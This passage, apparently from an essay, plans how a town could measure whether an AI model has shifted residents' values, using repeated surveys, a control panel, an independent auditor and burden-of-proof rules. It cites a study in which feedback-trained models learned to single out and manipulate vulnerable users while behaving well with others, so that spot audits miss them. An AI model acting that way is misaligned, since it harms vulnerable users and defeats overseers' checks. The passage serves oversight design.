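Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgement had actually become distorted. But their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm within the same conversation, and they warn against treating the result as evidence that it never happens. For privacy reasons they studied each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone's values over months. The valley would need that longer record, and only the developer could provide it, by linking the logs.

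An outside check of a few accounts could also miss the problem. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained on simulated user feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

### What to arrange beforehand

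Once the argument has started, the valley can no longer collect most of the evidence it needs. The arrangements suggested here follow from the earlier evidence on measurement and trials, but they are an illustration and have not been tested.

The principals would begin by surveying the same people several times, with the same questions, before the assistant arrives. The results would show how values were already changing and how much answers vary by chance. The surveys could also ask which kinds of influence residents would accept from the assistant. Asking later whether residents endorse the changes they went through would help identify the changes that people approve of both before and after, which are the easiest to count in full.

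Next, a lottery would choose a low-exposure panel of residents who agree to go without the assistant or to use a version that only reports water levels. Researchers would have to choose between these two options first, because that choice sets the baseline. To estimate AI's part with an interval as narrow as 0 to 4 points, a simple comparison needs about 4,500 people on the panel and as many outside it. Adjusting for earlier answers reduces that number, but a small town may have to accept a wider interval. The panel would still hear the assistant's arguments from neighbours, so it would also help to introduce the assistant a year later in one district.

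An independent auditor would hold the survey data and keep a dated record of every update to the assistant. With residents' consent, the auditor could link their logs to their survey answers and look for small groups that the assistant treats differently. The auditor would also need the power to publish without the developer's approval, and someone other than the developer would have to choose and pay the auditor.

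Finally, the principals would agree on a burden of proof, which can matter as much as the data. With an estimate of 2 and an interval from 0 to 4, there are at least three defensible results:

| Burden of proof | Seats for the safety-first view |
|---|---|
| Anyone who blames the AI must rule out a zero effect | 38 |
| Use the best estimate | 36 |
| Anyone who wants more seats must rule out AI influence | 34 |

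A small, imprecise study produces a wide interval, which helps the townspeople under the first standard because it is more likely to include zero, and helps the fishers under the third because its upper end is higher. The principals should therefore set the study's size when they set the standard. They also need a rule for missing evidence. If the developer refuses to release the logs, fining the developer would be fairer than taking seats from the town, which would punish residents for something they can't control.
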